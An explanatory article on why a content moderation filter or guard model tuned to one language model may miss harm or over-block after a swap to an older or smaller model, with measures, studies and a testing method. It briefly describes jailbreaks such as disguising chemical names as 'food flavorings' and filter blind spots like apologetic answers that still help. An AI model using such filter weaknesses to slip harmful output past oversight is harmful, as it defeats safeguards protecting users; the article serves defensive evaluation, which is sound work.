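# Why a moderation filter tuned to one language model may fail on an older or smaller one

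## What a moderation filter does and how it comes to fit one model

A moderation filter automatically checks the text that goes into or comes out of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It scores each request or answer for how harmful the text appears, and blocks or flags anything that scores above a chosen threshold. The model can also refuse a request itself because of its training, and a user can't always tell whether the filter or the model was responsible for a refusal. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports both to programmers under the single label "refusal" and uses a second field to identify the filter, if one was triggered.

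Developers usually build, test and tune a filter with one particular model, and may later replace the model but keep the filter. The filter may still work if the replacement is older or smaller, since a weaker model might be easier to police. Checking this requires knowing what the filter takes as input and how much of the filter was based on the first model.

### What the filter reads

Some filters read only the request. They work before the model has written anything, and their input would be the same whichever model stood behind them. (Roughly the same: users, and attackers in particular, adapt their requests to the model they are dealing with.)

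Some moderation filters read the user's request, and others read the model's answer. The usual tool is a guard model, a language model trained to label text safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, built at Meta. This model can judge either requests or answers, depending only on how its instructions are worded. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score.

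*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) writes the difference between request filters and answer filters in symbols. If X is the request and f is the deployed model, the answer is R = f(X). A request filter estimates p(Y | X), the probability of the label Y given the request, while an answer filter estimates p(Y | X, R), the probability of Y given both the request and the answer. The model f appears only in the second expression, through R, so replacing f changes the text that the answer filter processes even if users send exactly the same requests.

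A harmful answer can look harmless when read without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemicals. Its remedy is an exchange classifier, a filter that reads the answer together with the request and updates its score as the model writes, so it can cut the answer off midway.

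An activation probe reads no text at all. As a language model processes each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer. These numbers are its activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding w and b.

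A probe needs little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a separate guard model of 4 billion parameters. But such a probe has 188,416 weights (46 × 4,096), and each is fitted to the activation at a particular position in a particular model. A smaller model with fewer layers lacks the activations that some of those weights are meant to multiply.

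Developers also combine these kinds of filter. In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe watches every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a guard model made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe, which reads one model's activations, and 0.45 on the guard model, which reads text, so the system is only partly a text filter.

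### How a filter is made

Building a filter starts with deciding what to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write this decision down as a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not content about purifying restricted chemicals.

How much a developer wants to block depends on what the model could help someone do. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Anthropic builds its safeguards to match a model's capabilities. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses, produced new training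 data from them, and retrained and rechecked the filter. If the launch version had been used with a model much weaker in biology, it would have blocked many questions that the model could have answered safely.

Next, the developer needs examples, which can be requests, answers to them, or both. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from an existing set of conversations and had one of Meta's internal Llama models write the answers, some cooperative and some refusing. That gave them 13,997 labelled requests and answers.

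Harmful answers are hard to collect for training a filter because a model with safety training seldom writes them. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, got theirs from a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They also collected the written-out reasoning of several models, including DeepSeek-R1. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, trained to assist but not to refuse. The model that wrote the harmful training answers may therefore differ from the one the filter guards during testing or later use, so "the first model" may be more than one model.

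Then someone labels the examples. At Meta, members of an in-house red team (people who attack the company's own systems) labelled them by hand. The Qwen Team had several Qwen models vote on the labels and used a small set of human labels as a reference. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) draws on more than 55 public datasets and uses DeepSeek-R1 to add a category and an explanation to each example. When a model does the labelling, the filter learns that model's judgement on borderline cases. Pooling dozens of datasets also makes it hard to tell which models wrote which examples.

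Developers usually train a filter by fine-tuning an existing language model, that is, by continuing its training on the labelled examples. The starting model can be another link between the filter and the model it guards. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 began as Llama-3.1-8B and the guard model WildGuard as Mistral-7B. Sharma and colleagues made their prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it to guard the same model. The mix of examples also matters. The Qwen Team report that doubling the proportion of safe examples from an even split made their guard model let more borderline text through.

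A trained filter produces scores, and the developer must choose the threshold above which it blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their request and answer filters. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) while staying under fixed limits on blocked harmless requests. One limit applied to multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where the refusal rate could be at most half a percentage point higher than the same model's rate without any filter. Blocking a harmless request that the model would have refused anyway doesn't raise this rate, but the same block can count as a new refusal when the filter is used with a model that refuses less often.

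Finally, the developer pays people to try to get past the filter. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants, set them ten dangerous questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to them. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer contained at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give. An attack can fail because the filter blocks it, because the model refuses, or because the model misunderstands a heavily disguised question and gives a useless reply. Only the first kind of failure is due to the filter, so this kind of test measures the model and the filter together.

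### How another model ends up behind the filter

A company may find a fault in a new model and restore the previous one (a rollback). It may offer a cheaper tier that runs on a smaller model, or ship a reduced version that runs on a phone. It may also send requests to another model when the main one is blocked or unavailable (a fallback). In each case the filter is separate software, and it is easy to leave it in place.

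A filter doesn't always stay in place when the model changes. Anthropic notes that when its filters send a request from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, the older model has its own safety systems. Anyone planning a switch should first check which filter will be running afterwards.

The filter may still work after a swap, despite all these ties to the original model. A guard model trained on answers from many sources, for example, may work well with a new model. Testing whether the filter fails requires a few measures.

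### The basic measures

A filter's recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. A filter that reads answers might have a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Neither figure measures precision, the share of blocked answers that really are harmful. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are harmful. Here is the same filter on 100,000 answers at two base rates.

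| | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers blocked (75%) | 75 | 750 |
| Harmless answers | 99,900 | 99,000 |
| Harmless answers blocked (1%) | 999 | 990 |
| All blocked answers | 1,074 | 1,740 |
| Precision | 75 / 1,074 ≈ 7% | 750 / 1,740 ≈ 43% |

In general, with base rate π, recall r and false-alarm rate a:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

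At the lower base rate, about 93 of every 100 blocked answers are harmless. The filter is identical in both columns.

Low base rates are normal. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful requests make up a negligible part of real traffic, although half of the roughly 70,000 prompts in their training data are harmful. On a test set split the same way, the example filter would have a precision of 75 / (75 + 1), or about 99%. Its precision on live traffic would be much lower because harmful requests are rarer there.

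The base rate of harmful answers also depends on the model. If a replacement model complies with dangerous requests that its predecessor refused, more of its answers are harmful, and the filter's precision rises even though the filter is unchanged.

Recall and the false-alarm rate are measured at a single threshold. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, so it covers all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and random scoring would give 0.5.

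AUC is a limited measure of how a filter performs in use. The example filter's two figures are compatible with any AUC from about 0.74 to nearly 1, depending on how the scores are distributed on either side of the threshold. If a replacement model's answers, harmful and harmless, all scored lower by the same small amount, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but fewer harmful answers would exceed the old threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compute AUC only over false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, because the ordinary AUC is a poor guide to performance at the low rates a usable product needs.

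Calibration is the agreement between a filter's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a filter is well calibrated, then of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, about 90 in 100 are correct. The usual summary, which Liu and colleagues adopt, is the expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

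ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose 800 verdicts have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, while 200 have an average confidence of 70% and 60% are right. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. If the example filter assigned 99% confidence to every block, it would look well calibrated on the evenly split test set, where about 99% of its blocks would be correct. With 1 harmful answer in 1,000, only 7% of its blocks would be correct.

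When a new model replaces the old one, a filter can fail by missing harmful text or by blocking harmless text. If 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful and recall drops from 75% to 60% with the new model, 40 harmful answers in every 100,000 get through, up from 25. If instead the false-alarm rate doubles to 2%, the filter blocks 1,998 harmless answers, up from 999. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same but the new model writes ten times as many harmful answers, 250 of them get through. Users are then worse off than in either of the other cases, even though the filter works as well as it did before.

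## Listing what the filter learned from its first model

A filter's developers know which models wrote its training examples, which attacks their testers tried and what they wanted its rules to prevent. Collecting these facts before testing helps an operator decide what to check, because a model swap can go wrong in several ways that each need a different test.

### What a swap can change

As before, π is the base rate, r the filter's recall and a its false-alarm rate. Of a model's answers, a share π(1 − r) are harmful and get through, and a share (1 − π)a are harmless and blocked. A new model can word its answers differently, or give harmful ones more or less often. The operator may also change which answers count as harmful.

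A change in wording changes the filter's inputs, which can move both r and a. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect by having a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet lists, news reports or stories without changing the content. Human annotators gave the new versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals, but guard models were less consistent. On the stories, WildGuard missed 12% of the harmful answers, up from 2%, and a classifier from the HarmBench test suite missed 36%, up from 12%. Llama Guard 3 erred the other way, blocking 18% of the harmless answers, up from 12%. These numbers are small (WildGuard's rise is five answers), and few replacement models will answer everything as a story, but style alone did change the error rates.

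A change in the base rate affects π but not r or a. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) gives a small example with two sizes of Llama 3 on HarmBench's harmful requests. A guard model gave the 3B version a safety score of 95.75% and the 1B version 92.25%. If these scores are read as shares of safe answers, the smaller model gave harmful answers nearly twice as often (7.75% against 4.25%), so a filter with the same recall on both would let through nearly twice as many. The guard model's mistakes may account for some of the gap.

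A filter's false-alarm rate can change when the operator redefines what counts as harmful, even if the text stays the same. Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 1,000 answers about biology. Under the rules for a very capable model, 100 of the 1,000 are harmful, and the filter blocks 80 of them, so its false-alarm rate is 20/900, or 2.2%. For a weaker model, the operator decides that only 25 of the same 1,000 answers would help anyone do harm, and the filter blocks 20 of those. Recall is still 80%, but the false-alarm rate is now 80/975, or 8.2%.

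The effect can be large. The guard model in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as safe or unsafe. Treating it as unsafe raised the 8B version's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 76.0 to 91.4 on one public test but lowered it from 82.8 to 68.9 on another. Presumably the people who labelled the two tests had different standards for what counts as unsafe.

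### The inventory

| What to list | What mainly changes | More likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Models that wrote the training answers | Inputs | Either |
| What the first model refused | Base rate, and inputs where refusals are half-hearted | Missed harm |
| Attacks used in testing | Inputs and base rate | Missed harm |
| Tokenizer, chat template, activations | Inputs | Either, sometimes total failure |
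| Policy choices that assumed a capable model | What counts as harmful | False alarms |

The entry for training answers should list the sources of the harmful and harmless examples separately, since a base model or a helpful-only model may have written the harmful ones. If one model wrote most of the harmful examples, the filter may have learned that model's length, layout and phrasing as well as the harm itself. An older or smaller model has different habits. If its harmful answers are short and vague where the training examples were long and detailed, the filter is likely to miss them. If a base model wrote the harmful examples, the filter may also flag harmless answers that ramble in the same way.

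If the first model refuses most dangerous requests, the filter has little to catch, and its operator may never learn how much it misses. A replacement that refuses less often will expose those misses. Refusals in the filter's training data can also mislead it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two widely used training sets and found that almost every refusal was labelled "harmless". Guard models trained on such data tend to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, and can pass a harmful answer because it comes with an apology. A replacement that apologises and then helps anyway would produce such answers, and reading some of its transcripts can show whether it does this.

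The list of attacks leaves out old tricks that the first model's training defeated, because testers who attack a model and its filter together keep the attacks that succeed. They don't learn whether the filter would have stopped those tricks, which may still work on the model's predecessor. A smaller model may be less vulnerable to elaborate attacks, such as requests in cipher, because it can't follow them. Even when the filter is tested alone, a good score on familiar attacks can be misleading. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), guard models were less accurate on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 from public collections, which suggests that they had overfitted to the public prompts or seen some of them in training.

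A filter can also depend on its first model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each a number. Qwen makes a streaming guard model that takes these numbers as input, and recommends it for models that share Qwen3's tokenizer. For any other model, the operator has to convert the text into Qwen3's vocabulary and feed it in piece by piece. Otherwise, the same number could stand for different text in each vocabulary, making the scores unreliable. Running a few test sentences through the filter should reveal the problem.

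A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. Guard models have templates too, and some are sensitive to changes in them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* found that accuracy across seven templates varied by 1.0 percentage points for Qwen3Guard-8B and by 20.7 for ShieldGemma-2B. The guard's template needn't change when the guarded model does. But if the code between them strips out the first model's markers and the replacement uses different ones, stray markers end up in the text that the guard reads. Only a test can show whether a probe fitted to one model's activations works on another's.

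The last item is policy. When Fable 5 launched with its broad block on biology, requests in that field and in cybersecurity fell back to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*. Anthropic later described a fallback to Opus 5 for biology, reasoning that this model can give a malicious user less help. Anthropic also explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may pass requests for exploits or penetration testing to Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar route to GPT-5.2. All these arrangements assume that the fallback model may answer some requests that the main one should not. If an operator also put the main model's request filter in front of the fallback, it would block every request that arrived there, because it had already flagged each of them.

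Policy can also be too permissive. A developer might leave questions about medicine doses unfiltered because the first model answers them accurately. A smaller model that gets the doses wrong would then cause harm that no filter rule covers.

### Filters learned from one model's errors

An inventory shows where a filter depends on its first model, but not how strongly. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) measures the strength of that dependence for an unusually simple kind of filter, using Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 7B and 14B), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

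Kim and colleagues first sampled a model's outputs on a task. An automatic check, such as a compiler, separated good outputs from bad ones and sorted the bad ones by type of error. GPT-5.4-mini then read examples of each type and wrote short Python functions to recognise them. Each function tested the beginning of an output to determine whether to reject it. They kept a function only if it wrongly rejected no more than about 1% of valid outputs, both from the same model and from an outside collection. They repeated the process twice, each time with the existing filters switched on, to find errors the earlier rounds had missed.

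The tasks were to write code in MLIR (a language used inside compilers), chemically valid and drug-like molecules in text notation, summaries of personnel conversations without private details, and TypeScript functions. An appendix adds SQL database queries. The table gives the share of bad outputs that the filters caught, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Same model's errors | Other models' errors | Ratio |
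|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR code | 69.4% | 24.4% | 0.35 |
| Molecules | 56.7% | 13.9% | 0.24 |
| Leaks in summaries | 83.4% | 68.1% | 0.82 |
| TypeScript | 68.6% | 65.3% | 0.95 |
| SQL | 36.3% | 22.8% | 0.63 |

The MLIR filters transferred poorly between models because the models made different mistakes. Qwen 7B often called operations that don't exist, and a filter for three of their names triggered on 35% of its errors. Qwen 14B more often gave a real operation the wrong number of inputs. The most common leak from every model was a person's name, usually in a stock phrase such as "approved by John". A filter that looks for "named" or "called" before a capitalised word can catch leaked names from any model.

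One filter inflates the TypeScript ratio, which looks the best of all. The filter, learned from Qwen 1.5B, rejects any output that begins with blank space. This works for Qwen 1.5B because its outputs that begin this way are almost always empty functions that don't compile. Gemma often puts a blank line before a valid function, so the filter rejects most of what Gemma writes. It therefore catches 100% of Gemma's errors, but it also blocks valid code, which the table doesn't count. Without this filter, Qwen 1.5B's set catches 56% of Gemma's errors.

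That correction lowers the cross-model average by only about two points. The ratio is also high because Gemma's filters caught just 4% of Gemma's own TypeScript errors, which lowers the same-model average. Filters for the other four models caught an average of 84.8% of their own model's errors.

The results between Qwen sizes are more useful than the averages for someone moving to a smaller model. These results compare filters from the 14B model with the 1.5B model's own filters.

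| Task | 14B filters on 14B errors | 14B filters on 7B errors | 14B filters on 1.5B errors | 1.5B filters on 1.5B errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR code | 84.8% | 11.8% | 23.1% | 74.7% |
| Leaks in summaries | 82.7% | 81.3% | 69.8% | 95.3% |
| SQL | 46.2% | 17.6% | 25.8% | 74.9% |

(TypeScript is missing because Kim and colleagues give two figures for the 14B filters on that model's own errors, 74.4% and 43.6%.)

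Being in the same model family helped little with MLIR. The leak filters worked nearly as well on the 7B model as on the 14B model, but they missed about 30% of the 1.5B model's leaks, while that model's own filters missed about 5%.

Only the leak task resembles moderation, because it applies a rule about content to ordinary prose. The other tasks measure whether a model can write valid code or chemistry. But nobody was trying to extract the names when they leaked, and a determined user could probably get them in a form that no list of phrases covers.

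A guard model also differs greatly from a handful of Python functions based on one model's mistakes. It begins with broad knowledge of language and often trains on answers from many models, so it ought to carry over better than these filters did. The study gives reason to expect losses where harm shows up in one model's peculiar habits, but its percentages are not forecasts for a guard model. Kim and colleagues also did not test a model against its own predecessor.

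### When the first model makes few mistakes

The filters learned from Gemma's outputs caught only 4% of its errors because there were few errors to learn from. About 95% of Gemma's TypeScript compiled, so a sample of 500 outputs contained only 25 bad ones, and GPT-5.4-mini proposed just a few filters from them. Filters learned from models that made more mistakes caught far more of Gemma's errors, 44% for Qwen 7B's filters and 48% for Llama's, though some of these catches may be luck, as in the whitespace case.

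The same thing happened with leaks, probably the study's closest example of a filter built around a well-behaved chatbot. Gemma's summaries were free of leaks 98.2% of the time, so about 9 in 500 contained one. The filters learned from Gemma caught 59.4% of Qwen 1.5B's leaks and 43.1% of Llama's, while those models' own filters caught 95.3% and 90.8%. If the filter's owner had replaced Gemma with either of these smaller models, the filter would have missed around half the leaks. The owner would have had little warning from the filter's record with Gemma, which hardly ever leaked anything.

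One exception is that Gemma's TypeScript filters, which did poorly on Gemma itself, caught 71.4% of Qwen 1.5B's errors. It isn't clear why. The weaker model may have made many elementary mistakes that even a few crude filters could catch, or the filters may have been rejecting its good code too.

The shortage is worse in moderation, where a good first model may rarely give a harmful answer. If it gives one in every 10,000 answers, finding 25 would mean labelling about 250,000 answers. Base models and helpful-only models can supply enough harmful examples, but the filter then learns from the writing of a model that may resemble neither the first model nor its replacement. The inventory should therefore record how many of the harmful examples came from the first model itself. If none did, and few harmful answers got past the filter, that may be more because the model rarely gave them than because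 the filter caught them.

### Detectors for GPT-2

An older experiment is more encouraging. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, holding back the larger ones while it studied how people might misuse them. As part of that work, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, tested whether a detector of machine-written text would work across sizes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it, to tell the output of one size of GPT-2 from human-written web pages. Then they tested it on every size, with 5,000 human and 5,000 machine passages each time.

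Detectors worked well when trained on a larger model's text and tested on a smaller model's, but less well the other way round. In the most robust set-up, training on the 1.5B model's text gave accuracies between 94.4% and 97.1% on all four model sizes. When the training text came from the smallest model, accuracy fell to 75.4% in one pairing, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* also concludes that larger models' text is harder to classify, but that training on it makes a detector more accurate and robust.

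So the change that matters here, from a large first model to a small replacement, is in the favourable direction. But these detectors identify authorship, not harm. Everything GPT-2 writes is a positive example for them, whether it is a cake recipe or propaganda, and the best model supplies as many examples as the worst. A detector that can pick up the faint traces in a large model's text will probably detect the plainer ones in a small model's. Harm is not necessarily easier to detect in a smaller model's text, and a small model's muddled instructions for making a poison might be harder to recognise than a large model's clear ones.

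The tests by Kim and colleagues also show no consistent advantage for filters from either smaller or larger models. With leaks, filters from Qwen 1.5B caught 80.8% of the 14B model's errors, while filters from the 14B model caught 69.8% of the 1.5B model's. With MLIR, filters from the larger model did better on the smaller one's errors (23.1% against 6.2%). Where small-model filters do better, one likely reason is that a small model makes more mistakes to learn from.

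*Smaller Language Models are Better* (2023) varied the size of the model used to detect machine-written text rather than the size of the model that wrote it. A detector based on a model with 125 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.81 on ChatGPT's text, while one based on a model with 6 billion reached only 0.45. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) finds that even strong detectors lose accuracy on text unlike their training data, and that combining more training datasets doesn't fully fix this.

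The GPT-2 experiment also showed that a detector's accuracy can depend on the sampling method, which picks each next word using the probabilities the model assigns, and not only on model size. When Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector on the 1.5B model's text from one sampling method, its accuracy on the same model's text from another method could drop to about 50%. An operator can change the sampling method without replacing the model, so the inventory should record the sampling settings behind the training answers as well as the names of the models that wrote them.

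## Testing a text-reading filter on the replacement's answers

An inventory suggests where a filter might fail, but to find out whether it does, the operator has to test it on answers the replacement wrote. The operator can send the same requests to both models and compare the results. A filter that reads only requests doesn't need this test.

### The paired-answer test

The operator collects harmful and harmless requests and sends each one to the first model and to the replacement, using the settings users will get. People then label both sets of answers under one written rule, ideally without knowing which model wrote an answer or how the filter scored it. The operator runs the unchanged filter on both sets at its usual threshold. Some guard models use different thresholds for requests and answers, such as 0.5 and 0.8 respectively in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026). The operator then calculates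 recall and the false-alarm rate for each model and each type of harm.

The replacement's answers need new labels, because the labels from the first model's test describe different answers. Reusing the old labels would save money but distort the filter's measured error rates. Suppose the first model gave harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 requests, and the replacement gives harmful answers to the same 20 and to 40 more. The filter blocks 45 of the replacement's 60 harmful answers (15 of the 20 and 30 of the 40), along with 9 of its 940 harmless ones. The filter's recall is 75% and its false-alarm rate is about 1%. Under the old labels, the 30 correct blocks on the 40 additional harmful answers would count as false alarms, raising that rate to about 4%. The other 10 would count as correct passes, so the results would omit two thirds of the filter's misses.

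Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues ran a similar test in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). They sent 520 harmful requests to both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using an automated attack that adds a string of odd characters to each request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers without seeing any filter's output. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and totals.

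| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 22 | 26 |
| Caught by HarmBench classifier | 17 (77%) | 10 (38%) |
| False alarms, HarmBench classifier | 6 of 498 | 0 of 494 |
| Caught by OpenAI Moderation | 7 (32%) | 6 (23%) |
| False alarms, OpenAI Moderation | 11 of 498 | 34 of 494 |

The HarmBench classifier flagged 23 of Llama 2's answers and 10 of Llama 3's, but the two models gave nearly the same number of harmful answers. The classifier missed more of Llama 3's. Without fresh labels, an operator might have concluded that Llama 3 was the safer model.

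An operator who rolled back from Llama 3 to Llama 2 would have gotten better results from two filters. The HarmBench classifier's recall was twice as high on Llama 2, and OpenAI Moderation raised fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 did well on both models, missing only three harmful answers in total, so it must have caught at least 86% of the harmful answers from each.

The HarmBench classifier's recall was measured on only 22 and 26 harmful answers, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 57% to 90% and 22% to 57% respectively. Measuring a recall of about 80% to within 10 points takes roughly 60 harmful answers. If the replacement gives a harmful answer one time in 20, collecting that many takes about 1,200 requests for each type of harm.

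Splitting the results by type of harm is still useful. Of the HarmBench classifier's 16 misses on Llama 3, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. A single recall figure would not show this, and it can also change with the mix of types even if the filter's accuracy on each type stays the same. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), which tested requests rather than answers, found that WildGuard caught 96.9% of violent content but 57.7% of threats. If those rates held for answers, overall recall would be 89% for a model whose harmful answers were 80% violence and 20% threats, and 66% for a replacement with the opposite mix.

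The operator can also separate out the requests that drew harmful answers from both models. If the filter's recall is lower for the replacement's answers to these requests, that suggests the cause is how the replacement words them. Recall on the requests that only the replacement answered harmfully shows how well the filter catches material that the first model never produced.

### Labelling the answers

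The labelling rule matters more than usual when the replacement is weaker, because a weak model may try to help with something dangerous and fail. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the test suite and classifier of that name, counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly attempted the task, even if the code it wrote would not run. Wan and colleagues apply a similar standard to weapons and hacking, but count fake news only if it could plausibly do harm, which excludes obvious jokes. Both rules would count a small model's broken malware as harmful, but only the *HarmBench* rule would count its ridiculous fake news story. Either rule can be reasonable, but using a different one for each model would look like a change in the filter.

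Labelling every answer takes a lot of work, most of it spent on plain refusals. The same experiment suggests that labelling only the answers flagged by at least one automatic judge would find nearly all the harmful ones with much less work. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the answers, including the three filters above. All eight passed 918 of the 1,040 answers, all eight flagged 10, and they disagreed on the other 112. Llama Guard 3 missed only three of the 48 harmful answers, so at least 45 were among the 122 that one or more judges flagged. Labelling only those 122 would have taken about an eighth of the work.

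That shortcut depends on at least one judge being good. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found kinds of request on which several judges agreed almost every time and were consistently wrong. An operator who takes the shortcut should therefore also label a random sample of the answers that every judge passed. The worst choice would be to label only the answers that the filter under test flagged, because the operator would then never find the ones it missed.

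### Nine guard models on ten models' answers

Liu and colleagues ran the widest published comparison of this sort, scoring nine guard models on answers from ten models. The answers came from a HarmBench collection of human-labelled responses to various jailbreak attacks. They grouped the answers by the model that wrote them and dropped the smallest groups, which left 540 answers in groups of 33 to 69. Unlike a paired test, this doesn't guarantee that every model received the same requests.

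They measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 100 and reaches 100 only if the guard catches everything harmful and blocks nothing else. The table gives each guard's lowest and highest F1 across the ten models, the gap between them, and the gap without Llama 2.

| Guard model | Training answers from | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Gap | Gap without Llama 2 |
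|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama | 44.4 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama | 70.0 | 88.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama | 60.0 | 91.2 | 31.2 | 17.4 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 31.2 | 89.3 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | Mistral | 33.3 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 |
| MD-Judge | Not given | 55.6 | 92.6 | 37.0 | 18.4 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | Many models | 70.6 | 100.0 | 29.4 | 13.8 |
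| HarmBench (Mistral) | Many models | 80.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 15.6 |
| WildGuard | Many models | 80.0 | 94.5 | 14.5 | 12.9 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to training data. They say the Llama Guard and Aegis models perform unevenly on answers from other sources because they were trained on answers from only one, while guards trained on answers from many models generalise better. If they are right, an operator could use a guard's training sources to help predict how well it will work after the model is replaced.

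Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 both got their lowest F1 on Llama 2's answers, though they should do well there if a guard does best on the kind of answers it learned from. Every other guard also scored lowest on Llama 2, except Llama Guard 2, whose score there (71.4) was only slightly above its lowest. Since nearly every guard did worst on the same model, the cause is more likely something about that group of answers than what each guard learned from.

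The explanation still has some support when Llama 2 is left out. The three guards trained on many models' answers still have the smallest gaps, 12.9 to 15.6 points, compared with 17.4 to 29.0 for the guards trained on a single source. But two of the three are the HarmBench classifiers, whose developers had used this same collection to check their work, which partly explains their high and steady scores. WildGuard is therefore the only independent case.

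### How the base rate changes F1

A bigger problem is that F1 depends on the share of answers that are harmful. With base rate π, recall r and false-alarm rate a, as before:

F1 = 2πr / (πr + π + (1 − π)a)

If half the answers are harmful, a filter with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.05) = 0.84. If a tenth are harmful, its F1 is 0.16 / (0.08 + 0.1 + 0.09) = 0.59. The filter is equally good in both cases. F1 drops because precision falls when fewer answers are harmful, and F1 doesn't count the many harmless answers that the filter correctly lets through.

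The effect is much larger for filters that block freely. Here are two invented filters, each with the same recall and false-alarm rate throughout.

| Share of answers harmful | F1 of a strict filter (r = 95%, a = 30%) | F1 of a lenient filter (r = 65%, a = 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The strict filter's F1 more than doubles between the first row and the last, and the ranking of the two filters reverses. Real guards show a similar pattern. Aegis-Guard-Defensive scored far below Llama Guard 2 on Llama 2's answers (31.2 against 71.4) but well above it on Zephyr's (89.3 against 78.4). Most of that reversal could occur because Aegis-Guard-Defensive is strict and few of Llama 2's answers are harmful, while many of Zephyr's are. So the guards with the widest gaps may be the ones that raise the most false alarms, regardless of their training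 data.

Some of the figures from Harsh and colleagues also show how misleading F1 can be. They relabelled one of their collections under stricter and looser definitions of harm. As the share of unsafe items in their full test fell from 90.6% to 24.5%, Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 71.2% to 92.3%, yet its F1 fell from 0.819 to 0.494. (The labels changed as well as the base rate, so not all of the fall is due to arithmetic.)

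Settling the matter for the ten models would require the number of harmful answers in each group. Liu and colleagues give the size of each group, 69 for Llama 2 and 33 for Zephyr, but not its harmful share. *HarmBench* gives reason to think Llama 2's share was low, because it reports that the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat had the lowest average attack success of all the models it tested. Seven harmful answers among the 69 would reproduce all nine guards' F1 scores on Llama 2 exactly. But so would 14, and larger numbers may fit too, so the scores aren't enough to determine the true share.

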